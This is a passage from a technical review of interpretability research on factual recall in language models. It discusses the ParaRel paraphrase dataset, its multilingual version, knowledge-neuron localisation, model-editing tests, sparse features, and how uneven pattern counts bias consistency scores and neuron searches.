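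Monea and colleagues then adapted causal tracing by replacing the subject's tokens with a special non-text token instead of adding noise, because they had found that the results depended heavily on the type and amount of noise. They also restored all layers at one position together, which made the tracing 48 times faster for GPT-2 XL but meant it could no longer show which layer matters.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B, restoring the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect when the model ignored the paragraph. When the model followed the paragraph, no single component had a strong effect. Monea and colleagues conclude that using context is more distributed than recalling a fact.

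A classifier could also use the traces to distinguish the two kinds of answer. It classified 92.8% of GPT-2 XL's answers correctly, compared with 76.3% when it had only the probabilities from the normal and corrupted runs. Its most useful feature was the feed-forward effect at the subject's last token.

This supports the idea that the subject's last token is important for recall, but the comparison didn't control for other differences. The answers from memory and from context came from different facts and paragraphs, and the paragraphs that models followed may have been more plausible or more explicit. The result also varied between models. In early tests on the original LLaMA, the effects were spread over many tokens whether or not the model followed the paragraph.

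Fakepedia reuses ParaRel's facts and many of its sentences, but its localisation analysis doesn't compare several wordings of the same fact. It has a clear advantage over CounterFact because the model must first complete a prompt correctly without help.

### Translating the patterns

Fierro and Søgaard translated ParaRel into 45 other languages to create mParaRel, which they describe in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They used five machine-translation systems and took the names of subjects and objects from Wikidata. The systems translated patterns with placeholders in them, such as "[X] died in [Y]", because it was hard to find the subject and object in a translated full sentence. Fierro and Søgaard checked automatically that each translation still had both placeholders.

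The multilingual version of ParaRel included a translated pattern if at least two translation systems produced it. It also included everything from Microsoft Translator, which native speakers of several languages had judged to be good, and existing patterns from a multilingual version of LAMA. At least two systems agreed on 60% of the final patterns. The dataset excluded languages that covered too few relations or too few of the original prompts.

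Fourteen native speakers, covering 11 of the languages, then each reviewed a random half of the machine-translated patterns in their language. On average, they rejected 16% of the patterns and corrected 20%. The other 34 languages did not get this review.

Translating a pattern without its names also creates problems that are rare in English. In Russian, for example, the verb in "was born in" depends on the person's gender, and the city's name changes its ending after "in". A fixed pattern filled with the dictionary forms of names will often be ungrammatical, even if the translation is correct.

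The finished dataset averages 343 patterns per language, or 9.2 per relation, slightly more than the original. Fierro and Søgaard used it to test two masked models, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa). They allowed answers of more than one token, because a single-token limit would have excluded too many names in some languages. For each name, they gave the model as many blanks as the name has tokens and averaged the tokens' probabilities.

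Both models had an average Consistency of 43% across languages. In English, mBERT scored 53%, the same as the English-only BERT under the same conditions, so training on many languages did not noticeably reduce its consistency in English. Nearly all other languages scored lower than English, though Vietnamese was an exception.

Poor translations may explain some of this gap, but they don't appear to be the main cause. Removing and correcting patterns after the human review raised scores by only one or two points in a couple of languages. This evidence is limited, because the reviewers saw only half of the patterns in the languages they checked.

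In Japanese, mBERT often gave the same common wrong answer to several wordings of a prompt. When each prompt ended with a full stop, mBERT was slightly more consistent in Japanese (55%) than in English (54%), but much less accurate (13% compared with 37%).

Removing the full stop from the prompts lowered English BERT's accuracy from 39% to 32% and its Consistency from 57% to 53%, but raised mBERT's Consistency in simplified Chinese from 46% to 51%. Fierro and Søgaard removed the full stops for their comparison of languages because the translation systems had not used them uniformly. A left-to-right model answers before it reaches the full stop, so its prompts differ from a masked model's in this way too.

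### Following a fact across languages

mParaRel made it possible to ask whether models recall a fact in the same place in different languages. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, compared English with ten other languages in three models. XGLM and EuroLLM are left-to-right models, so they received only patterns that end with the object. The third, mT5, has a separate encoder that reads the whole prompt before a decoder writes the answer, so it could use every pattern.

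They made three changes to the data:

- They added aliases from Wikidata, so that a model could give a different name for the correct object.
- They removed prompts that contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by".
- Where enough data remained, they kept only facts available in all the languages, so that differences between languages would not come from different facts.

Removing prompts that contain the answer rules out the most obvious shortcuts through the subject's name. In Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian, the verb usually comes last, so fewer natural sentences end with the object. Keeping only shared facts in these languages left fewer than 1,000 examples for XGLM, so Fierro and colleagues used unmatched facts instead.

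For each fact, they tried every available pattern, then chose one at random from those that produced the right answer and used only that one in the tracing. A fact could therefore enter the analysis even if the model got it right under only one of eight wordings. Some languages had very few usable facts. XGLM answered correctly for 1,812 of 4,147 facts in English but only six of 1,790 in Japanese, so Japanese was left out of its analysis.

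In causal tracing, feed-forward networks had a strong effect at the subject's last token in EuroLLM's early layers and throughout mT5's encoder, with similar patterns across languages. XGLM showed no such effect, even in English, so the role that Meng and colleagues found for feed-forward networks at the subject is common but not universal. Near the end of the computation, both attention and feed-forward networks mattered in all three multilingual models, whereas attention dominated in GPT-2 XL.

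Fierro and colleagues then moved vectors between prompts in different languages. In one of their examples, the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish one is "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). They copied the vector at the last position of the English prompt to the same place in the Spanish one, repeating this for each layer. If the vector held the answer, the model should produce "Paris". If it held only the relation and the language, the model should apply them to Germany and answer "Berlin" in English.

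In EuroLLM, the second kind of answer appeared for 34% of English–Spanish pairs, 64% of English–Russian pairs and 76% of English–Korean pairs. The reverse (the first prompt's object in the second prompt's language) appeared less than 7% of the time in every language. So at some point the last position often represents what to retrieve and in which language, but not yet the answer.

A second experiment kept the subject but changed the relation. It put the vector from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). For 42% of the English–Spanish pairs, EuroLLM then answered the English prompt in Spanish, for example with "París". This worked in middle layers, before information about the output language had reached the last position. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time, and the experiment could not separate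 them.

Translating a prompt changes nearly every word, so these results provide better evidence that part of recall doesn't depend on particular words than most English paraphrases do. The evidence is strongest for the relation, which the model could take from an English sentence and apply to a subject in another language. The results don't show that a particular set of neurons stores the fact itself. The transfer failed for many pairs of prompts, although the model could answer both original prompts correctly. With Vietnamese, the first experiment produced the expected answer in only 16% of cases.

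### Selecting facts for a hallucination detector

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, September 2026) used ParaRel to select facts for finding neurons that could predict whether a model was about to give a false answer. The facts came from CounterFact, and the researchers kept only those in relations that ParaRel lists as N-1. They took their prompts from a separate collection with several wordings per fact.

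Researchers built 4,000 pairs of answers, one true and one false, for each of three left-to-right models with seven to eight billion parameters. The two answers in a pair came from the same relation but concerned different facts. The researchers excluded any fact that a model answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. This gives cleaner labels but removes the unstable facts that ParaRel was made to detect.

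They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much each one's contribution at the end of the prompt differed between true and false answers, then trained a simple classifier on the highest-ranked neurons. They measured the classifier's performance with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

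| Neurons given to the classifier | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Ranking the neurons helped when the classifier could use only a few, but with thousands, a random choice did slightly better. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every size from four to 256. On TruthfulQA the advantage was less reliable, and for Qwen there was none. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that information about a coming error is spread over many neurons, but note that they didn't test whether the selected ones cause the error.

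ParaRel's N-1 list includes occupation, so a true answer that names a person's second occupation could be labelled "hallucinated". Derogar Odolou and colleagues removed facts with uncertain alternative answers, which should reduce such errors, but they could remove only the cases they recognised.

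## Do the located neurons stay the same when the fact is reworded?

Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that score highly across most of a fact's prompts, so their results can't show how much the located neurons change from one wording to another. Measuring that requires locating neurons separately for each wording and comparing the results. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this with ParaRel in three left-to-right models: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Most of the neurons they found appeared for only one wording.

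### Comparing the neurons wording by wording

Chen and colleagues used 27,610 facts from 36 relations. For each prompt, they calculated attribution scores and kept every neuron above a threshold, without the later step that removes neurons few prompts share. Then they measured the overlap for each fact:

Overlap = neurons found for more than one prompt ÷ neurons found for any prompt

A stricter version would count only neurons found for every prompt. In the invented *Homeland* example, all five neurons passed for at least two prompts, so the overlap is 5/5. Only A and B passed for all five prompts, so the stricter score is 2/5. The lenient version is less affected by occasional errors in locating neurons. It also makes a low score more convincing, because high scores are so easy to get.

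The researchers called a fact consistent if its overlap was above a cut-off and inconsistent if it was below. They used two cut-offs, a fixed one of 10% and one set by Otsu's method, which splits a set of numbers into two groups that differ as much as possible. The last two columns give the average overlap in each group when neurons are located with Dai and colleagues' scoring method. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other ways of locating neurons.

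| Model | Cut-off | Inconsistent facts, by method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Overlap, consistent facts | Overlap, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fixed, 10% | 44–47% | 42% | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-2 | Otsu, about 15% | 55–60% | 53% | 24% | 6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Fixed, 10% | 60–61% | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Otsu, about 17% | 76–80% | 70% | 28% | 6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Fixed, 10% | 82–85% | 77% | 16% | 3% |
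| LLaMA3-8B | Otsu, about 8% | 76–79% | 70% | 14% | 3% |

The shares of consistent and inconsistent facts depend heavily on the cut-off, but overlap is low throughout. Across both groups combined, it averages about 13% in GPT-2, 11% in LLaMA2 and 5% in LLaMA3. Even among facts labelled consistent, at least seven in ten neurons typically belong to a single wording, so the label is generous. The three methods agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all three are variants of integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in overlap between consistent and inconsistent facts, but this was inevitable because they had used overlap to form the groups.

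When a prompt is reworded, the located neurons can stay much the same for one fact but change for another fact from the same relation. In the paper's illustration, two prompts about Suleiman I holding the position of shah activated much the same neurons, while two prompts about Christoph Ahlhaus holding the position of mayor activated different ones. Both facts use ParaRel's patterns for the same relation, so bad patterns alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers speculate that models have learned the consistent facts better, but they leave this for future work.

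The low overlap weakens the idea of knowledge neurons less than the percentages suggest, because Dai and colleagues expected each prompt to bring in neurons of its own. Suppose a fact has eight prompts and four neurons that score highly for all of them. If each prompt also has ten neurons that no other prompt shares, the overlap is 4 ÷ (4 + 80), or about 5%. Chen and colleagues would call this fact inconsistent, although Dai and colleagues' procedure would remove the 80 extra neurons and return the four shared ones. So a low overlap shows that one prompt isn't enough to locate a fact's neurons, but the fact may still have neurons that all its prompts share.

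Some of the prompts may also have lowered the overlap artificially. The paper's examples include "Joe Torre plays in ___ position" and "Bratislava and ___ are twin cities", but none of the three models can use the words after the blank. If the comparison included such prompts, the model was doing a different task under some wordings.

### Erasing a fact through one of its wordings

Chen and colleagues then tested whether disabling the neurons from one prompt also affects the fact's other prompts. They set the neurons' weights to zero and compared three selections:

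- the neurons found from one prompt
- the neurons found from any of the fact's prompts
- "steady" neurons, with a high average score across the prompts and little variation

To select the steady neurons, they subtracted 0.3 times the standard deviation of each neuron's score from 0.7 times its average, and kept neurons whose result was above 0.3 times the highest. The table shows the share of prompts the model failed after erasure, the share of unrelated prompts on which it kept its performance, and the relative rise in perplexity on ordinary text.

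| Model and facts | Neurons erased | Failed original prompt | Failed rewordings | Unrelated prompts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, consistent | One prompt's | 55% | 47% | 93% | 2% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | One prompt's | 50% | 9% | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | Any prompt's | 65% | 60% | 70% | 202% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | Steady | 55% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
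| LLaMA3-8B, consistent | One prompt's | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent | One prompt's | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent | Any prompt's | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent | Steady | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing one prompt's neurons barely affected the rewordings. Erasing all the prompts' neurons did affect them, but also doubled LLaMA3's perplexity and tripled GPT-2's. Replacing facts instead of erasing them gave similar results. After an edit to one prompt's neurons, the new answer carried over to 7–11% of the rewordings for inconsistent facts and 29–40% for consistent ones.

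For consistent facts, the erasure affected the rewordings almost as much as the original prompt, even though only about a fifth of the neurons overlapped. The shared neurons must therefore have contributed most to recalling these facts, which is roughly what Dai and colleagues had proposed.

In LLaMA3, erasing the steady neurons made the model fail 30% of the rewordings of inconsistent facts, up from 4%, and did little other damage. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view that the neurons are tied to the question. But it also suggests that many "inconsistent" facts do have neurons that matter under several wordings, and that a search through a single prompt misses them. The evidence is again circular, because the researchers appear to have chosen the steady neurons using the same rewordings on which they tested them.

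None of the selections erased facts reliably. LLaMA3 still passed about two thirds of the original prompts without the neurons located from those same prompts, so other parts of the model must also be able to produce the answers.

### Neurons for the question, and attention to choose them

Chen and colleagues' alternative, which they call query localisation, is that neurons are tied to a particular query instead of the fact behind it. A model may then have one group of neurons that produces "Beijing" for one wording and another group for a second wording. Attention determines which group becomes active.

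To support the first part, they suppressed and strengthened neurons while a model answered one prompt. The prompt's own neurons strongly affected the answer's probability for both consistent and inconsistent facts. For inconsistent facts, neurons from the other prompts had a much smaller effect, and the neurons common to all the other prompts had the smallest. For consistent facts, these differences were smaller. The result for common neurons is hard to interpret because an inconsistent fact may have few or none of them, and suppressing an empty set can't change anything.

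For the second part, they totaled the attention each position in the text received in each attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer). A position counted as a "knowledge synapse" if its total exceeded 0.3 times the average. Suppressing the attention to these positions lowered the activation of the prompt's own neurons and the probability of the correct answer. The activations of neurons from the other wordings and of randomly chosen neurons changed much less.

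This is evidence that the located neurons depend on what attention delivers, but it is weaker evidence that attention *selects* among several stores of the same fact. A cut-off of 0.3 times the average is low, so the experiment may have removed much of the information about the subject and relation. Neurons that respond to that information would become less active under any theory. Strengthening the attention had a much smaller effect than suppressing it, which Chen and colleagues take as further proof that attention selects facts and does not store them. However, strengthening a component that stored the fact could also have little effect once the answer was probable.

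### A similarity measure without a cut-off

Overlap depends on two thresholds, one for deciding which neurons count and another for deciding which facts are consistent. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* proposes a measure that needs neither. For each prompt, it lists the attribution scores of all the neurons as one long vector and scales the vector to length 1. With n prompts, the similarity is

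R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix formed from the n vectors. Its square measures how far the vectors point along one common direction. It equals n if they are all parallel and 1 if they are all at right angles, so R² runs from 0 to 1.

With two prompts, R² is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If we keep only neurons A and C from the *Homeland* example, the vectors are (0.10, 0.20) for "originally aired on" and (0.08, 0.00) for "premiered on". Scaled to length 1, these become about (0.45, 0.89) and (1, 0). The cosine is 0.45 × 1 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.45, which gives σ₁² = 1.45 and R² = 0.45. The prompts share neuron A, but R² is low because neuron C has the higher score for the first prompt and a score of zero for the second.

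The paper reports R² for 34 ParaRel relations and for tests of determiner-noun agreement, the rule that makes "those horses" correct and "that horses" wrong. There were eight agreement tests for BERT and four for each left-to-right model. The averages here weight every relation or test equally.

| Model | ParaRel relations | Average | Agreement tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.21–0.87 | 0.52 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.60 |
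| GPT-2 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.55 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.16–0.80 | 0.46 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.36 |

For facts in LLaMA-2, an average R² of 0.46 is compatible with an overlap of about 11% because overlap counts every neuron equally, while R² gives more weight to neurons with high scores. Suppose two prompts share one neuron with a score of 0.10, and each has nine others with scores of 0.03 that the other prompt lacks. The overlap is 1 in 19, or about 5%, but R² is about 0.55. Together, the results are what one would expect if the strongest neurons often recurred under a new wording while most of the weaker ones changed.

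However, high similarity doesn't guarantee that the recurring neurons are specific to one fact. The paper describes combining the vectors for all prompts in a dataset, so if a dataset covers a whole relation, neurons that favour any city or any television network would also raise R².

The paper's neuron counts support the view that shared neurons are scarcer in LLaMA-2 than in BERT or GPT-2. Before any adjustment, the researchers counted the neurons that passed for at least 70% of a fact's prompts. In LLaMA-2, 12 of the 34 relations averaged fewer than one such neuron per fact, so some of their facts had none. Only two relations in BERT and none in GPT-2 averaged that few.

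### Grammar localises too

In BERT, grammatical agreement is about as localised as facts are, and the neurons for both lie mostly in the top layers. In GPT-2, every agreement test scored below every ParaRel relation. LLaMA-2's results fall between those of the other two models. The claim that grammar and facts are equally localised is therefore well supported only for BERT, the model in which Dai and colleagues first found knowledge neurons.

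Even so, the BERT result affects how one interprets the original finding. BERT's neurons for singular and plural, which reflect a grammatical feature and not a stored fact, passed the same test as its knowledge neurons.

The neuron for plurals also has broader effects than a grammatical rule would predict. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* set its activation to zero and measured the probabilities of words that can come before a noun. The probabilities fell for "these" and "those", and also for "several", "various" and other plural words that had not been used to find the neuron. The neuron also affected "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but is grammatical before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The paper concludes that such neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that these "token expression patterns" do not amount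 to knowledge.

Someone defending knowledge neurons might say that this evidence alone doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion, because knowing which words go together is part of knowing a language, and a model may well store facts in the same way. But the comparison does undermine the step from "a few neurons recur across the prompts" to "these neurons store the fact".

The paper also repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. The separation of roles between feed-forward networks and attention did not appear for agreement or for many individual facts. It did appear in the average over many facts, but with an additional, weaker feed-forward effect near the end.

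### When an edit meets a reversed question or a synonym

ParaRel's paraphrases mostly change the words that express the relation. The same researchers used its facts to build two harder tests for ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues.

The symmetry test uses the relations "capital" and "capital of", which Wikidata labels P36 and P1376. For P1376, the researchers edited a model so that "Ottawa is the capital of" led to "Italy" instead of "Canada". They then asked for the capital of Italy and counted a success if Ottawa was more probable than Rome. For P36, they did the reverse. For example, they changed Canada's capital to Rome and checked whether Canada was now more probable than Italy after "Rome is the capital of". The tests contained 234 edits for P1376 and 703 for P36.

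The synonymy test uses field of work, P101. After an edit that moved the philosopher Anaxagoras into linguistics, the model should complete "Anaxagoras is a" with "linguist" rather than "philosopher". The researchers rewrote 50 fields as occupations and discarded faulty entries, such as one that had the historian Mark Mazower working "in the field of Balkans". This left 568 edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* gives these results:

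| Model | Relation | Edit worked on its own prompt | Edit passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Capital (P36), reversed | 99.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of (P1376), reversed | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work (P101), synonym | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital (P36), reversed | 100% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of (P1376), reversed | 100% | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work (P101), synonym | 100% | 58.4% |

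ROME had reached 96.4% on CounterFact's paraphrases, so an edit that holds under ordinary rewording can still fail when the question is reversed. This counts against the idea that the edit changed a single belief from which the model reasons, but it doesn't show that the model stores nothing. ROME changes what a feed-forward network produces for "Ottawa", and a question about Italy's capital never mentions Ottawa. A model could store facts so that they can be looked up in only one direction, just as a paper telephone directory can be searched by name but not by number.

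The P36 version is also somewhat unfair. A person who accepted that Canada had moved its capital to Rome might reasonably still complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", because nobody had said Italy's capital had changed. The equally low scores on the P1376 version are harder to excuse, since a country normally has one capital. In the synonymy test, each model only had to prefer one of two words, so success in just over half the cases is poor.

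### Contributing without being sufficient

Defenders of knowledge neurons can reply that a neuron may help to recall a fact without controlling the answer. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Setting a single neuron for plurals or singulars to zero clearly changed BERT's probabilities, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8% in the agreement test with the largest drop. For facts, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* cites tests by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer for 1.7% to 47.9% of facts, depending on the model and dataset. The failed erasures in LLaMA3 also fit this explanation.

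The reply still allows the neurons a causal role, but it weakens the claim that the fact is located in them. If the rest of the model can usually produce the answer without these neurons, then information about the answer is concentrated in them, but the fact as a whole is spread more widely. Suppressing the neurons located for subject-verb agreement had a smaller effect in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, perhaps because each neuron matters less in a larger model.

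### Several sets of neurons for the same fact

A fact may also survive because the model has a backup. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, an earlier paper from the group behind query localisation, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for "degenerate" knowledge neurons, a term borrowed from biology, where different structures can perform the same function. They searched a fact's knowledge neurons for pairs in which suppressing either neuron hardly changed the answer's probability but suppressing both lowered it substantially. They found such pairs in the original BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, so the pairs aren't just copies of a fact in different languages.

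If different wordings relied on different members of such pairs, a fact could have several stable locations and still show little overlap between wordings. The 2023 study can't confirm this because it used the multilingual version of LAMA instead of ParaRel and didn't compare paraphrases.

The pairs also have a simpler possible explanation. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and the other components leave it at even odds. With both neurons active, the answer has a probability of 99.8%. Removing one lowers this to 95.3%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. The pair passes the test for degeneracy even though each neuron just adds the same amount to the log-odds. Two neurons that both raise the probability of city names could produce this result without either storing the fact.

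Chen and colleagues also tried to recognise true statements from the average activation of degenerate neurons, which they found using other facts of the same type. For BERT in English, about half of the statements this method accepted were true, compared with 30% of those BERT accepted when asked directly. That is still too low to suggest that the neurons reliably record individual facts.

### Sparse features instead of neurons

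The neuron may be the wrong unit, since one fact may involve many neurons weakly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, drawn from a large set in which only a few are active at a time. If one feature corresponded to a fact, it might stay the same when the fact is reworded, even if the neurons varied.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared features with neurons in the language models Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using ParaRel's facts. Removing the most active features from the output of the blocks reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Removing just one feature reduced it by about 60%, three times as much as removing one neuron. The features were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of their activations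 had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real values, around four times the correlation for neurons.

Features have an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with facts. The most effective ones came from the vector a block passes on, which combines the outputs of attention, feed-forward networks and all earlier blocks. A knowledge neuron is one unit in one feed-forward network, so removing it takes away less.

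The researchers invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's Social Security number, and wrote six wordings of each in ParaRel's format. They trained the models on these facts and then tried to erase them by changing weights. The models failed about 80% of the original questions and 70% of the rewordings when features guided the changes, compared with about 65% and 25% when neurons did. Erasures guided by features therefore carried over to rewordings much better, and they also did less damage to unrelated facts.

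This is the best evidence that features are the more stable unit, but it is indirect. Chen and colleagues measured whether the erasure carried over to other wordings, which can happen even if different wordings activate different features. Facts learned in a short round of extra training may also be stored differently in the model's weights from facts that appeared many times among trillions of words of training text.

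### Entity neurons and circuits in 2026

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found more stable results in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* by searching for neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation rather than to a complete fact. Instead of using ParaRel, they took 200 well-known entities from the question set PopQA and wrote their own templates, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". These prompts keep the entity but change what is asked about it, whereas ParaRel's paraphrases keep the whole fact.

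For each entity, they chose the neuron that was most strongly and steadily active at the last token of the name. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Then they varied the names. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the results were similar when they used an acronym for the FBI or wrote "Paris" in other languages. ParaRel can't be used for this check because its paraphrases never change the subject's name.

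The neurons also affected recall. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a comparable selective effect. Multiplying by a negative number is harsher than switching a neuron off, because it pushes the model away from the entity.

Yona and colleagues therefore also tried the opposite. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average internal vector of many entities, and activated the named entity's neuron. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name. A correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron.

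The evidence was weaker in the other six models, and the tests of different names covered only a few entities in detail. Still, it suggests that one part of recall stays in the same place when a fact is reworded. The neuron gives access to information about Obama whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so it can be stable without storing either fact. It is also located at the subject's name, which Dai and colleagues would have missed because they searched at the blank in BERT.

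*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses paraphrases to find circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Its method averages a model's gradients over several paraphrases of each example, then looks for directions that the averaged gradients share. Averaging over four times as many paraphrases should halve the noise that comes from wording. In GPT-2 Small, the ten attention heads ranked highest for indirect object identification all belonged to a circuit already known from earlier research. In that task, which is not a ParaRel relation, the model must work out from a sentence with two names who receives something.

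Averaging over paraphrases assumes that they share a mechanism, so it can't test whether they do. The original search for knowledge neurons has the same limitation. This method also uses units much larger than neurons. It divides GPT-2 Small into 168 parts, each an attention head or a whole feed-forward matrix, while the model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Two wordings can easily rely on the same matrix but use different neurons inside it.

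## Do uneven pattern counts and awkward grammar distort the results?

ParaRel has two patterns for some relations and as many as 20 for others, and some of its patterns produce odd English. Either problem can change a score, or which neurons a search finds, even if the model's recall of the facts stays the same.

### How the number of patterns affects the scores

Suppose a model gives the same answer under every pattern of a relation except one. With n patterns, the exception disagrees with the n − 1 others, so (n − 2)/n of all pairs agree. This is 0% with two patterns, 50% with four and 90% with 20. One bad pattern can therefore lower Consistency much more in a relation with few patterns than in one with many.

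However, a relation with more patterns also has more that could go wrong, and on average the two effects cancel out. Consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen patterns agree, which need not depend on the number of patterns. If a model has a 90% chance of giving the right answer under each pattern, and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, two patterns agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The expected Consistency is therefore 82% for any number of patterns, but the score is noisier when there are fewer. For a single fact, its standard deviation is 38 percentage points with two patterns, 25 with four and 11 with 20.

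Averaging over hundreds of facts removes most of this noise, but not the effect of which patterns the annotators happened to choose, because every fact in a relation uses the same patterns. A relation with two patterns is scored on a single pair, while one with 20 patterns is scored on 190, yet both count equally in the overall average.

The measures that require success with every pattern, or with at least one, change with the number of patterns, n. In the table, success with one pattern is assumed to be independent of success with the others. Nine patterns is close to ParaRel's average per relation.

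| | 2 patterns | 4 patterns | 9 patterns | 20 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent-Acc, if each pattern works 90% of the time | 81% | 66% | 39% | 12% |
| Succ-Objs, if each pattern works 10% of the time | 19% | 34% | 61% | 88% |

A model that is equally reliable on two relations can thus have a Consistent-Acc of 81% on one and 12% on the other. Succ-Objs has the opposite bias, so a fact the model rarely gets right is more likely to count as known if its relation has many patterns. This bias also affects Know-Const and Unk-Const, which divide the facts in the same way. Accuracy is unaffected because it uses only the base pattern.

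Comparisons between models are safer than comparisons between relations, provided that every model gets the same patterns. If researchers drop the patterns that a left-to-right model can't use, that model's Consistent-Acc will rise for that reason alone. In the example with 90% reliability, going from ten patterns to six for "capital of" would raise the score from 35% to 53%.

Researchers can correct for this without writing new patterns. If a model gets a fact right with k of n patterns, the chance that m randomly chosen patterns all succeed is

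C(k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m patterns from n. A fact that succeeds with 18 of 20 patterns counts as a failure in Consistent-Acc, but with m = 4 it scores 3,060/4,845, or 63%. Using the same m for every relation makes their scores comparable, although a relation with fewer than m patterns has to be left out.

### How it affects the search for neurons

In their refining step, Dai and colleagues keep neurons that score highly for more than a set share of a fact's prompts, initially 70%. Because a neuron can only score highly on a whole number of prompts, the rule is stricter for some relations than for others. The table shows a neuron's chance of being kept if it scores highly on each prompt independently with a probability of 50% or 90%.

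| Patterns | Prompts a neuron must pass | Survival, if it passes half the time | Survival, if it passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 95% |
| 6 | 5 | 11% | 89% |
| 7 | 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 9 | 7 | 9% | 95% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 99% |

With 20 patterns, the filter removes nearly all the unreliable neurons and keeps nearly all the reliable ones. With four, it lets almost a third of the unreliable ones through. Out of 20 unreliable neurons, about six would pass the filter in a relation with four patterns, and fewer than one in a relation with 20. Adding a pattern can also weaken the filter slightly. It is weaker with seven patterns than with six, because both require five passes.

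Dai and colleagues leave out relations with fewer than four patterns, which avoids the worst cases. They also adjust the threshold for each relation, which evens out the number of neurons but not their reliability. With 20 patterns, raising the threshold by five percentage points means a neuron must pass one more prompt. With four, every threshold from 50% to 70% requires three passes, and 75% requires all four. Requiring the fourth pass lowers the survival rate of the unreliable neurons from 31% to 6%, but it also lowers the rate for the reliable ones from 95% to 66%. Two relations may therefore both average three neurons per fact, but the set for the relation with fewer patterns is more likely to include a neuron that passed by chance or leave out a useful one.

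Chen and colleagues' overlap score is the number of neurons found for more than one prompt divided by the number found for at least one. Adding prompts can raise or lower this score. If every neuron has a 10% chance of being found for each prompt, the overlap rises from about 5% with two prompts to 69% with 20. If four neurons are found for every prompt and each prompt also adds ten of its own, the overlap falls from 17% to 2%. A difference in overlap between two relations is therefore hard to interpret unless they have the same number of prompts.

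### Why 20 patterns are worth fewer than 20

Treating success under each pattern as independent is a simplification, and BERT-large's results differ greatly from what it predicts. The model's Accuracy is 48.1%. If it had this chance of success under each of nine patterns, independently and for every fact, its Consistent-Acc would be about 0.1%. Elazar and colleagues measured 29.5%. The gap exists partly because some facts are easier than others, so a model that succeeds with one pattern will probably succeed with the next, and partly because many patterns are nearly the same.

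The relation "named after" has five patterns built on one phrase:

- [X] is named in [Y]'s honor
- [X] was named in [Y]'s honor
- [X], named in [Y]'s honor
- [X], which is named in [Y]'s honor
- [X], which was named in [Y]'s honor

They differ only in tense and in whether they use a relative clause. A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much such patterns are worth. If the results of any two patterns have a correlation of ρ, an average over n patterns is as precise as an average over

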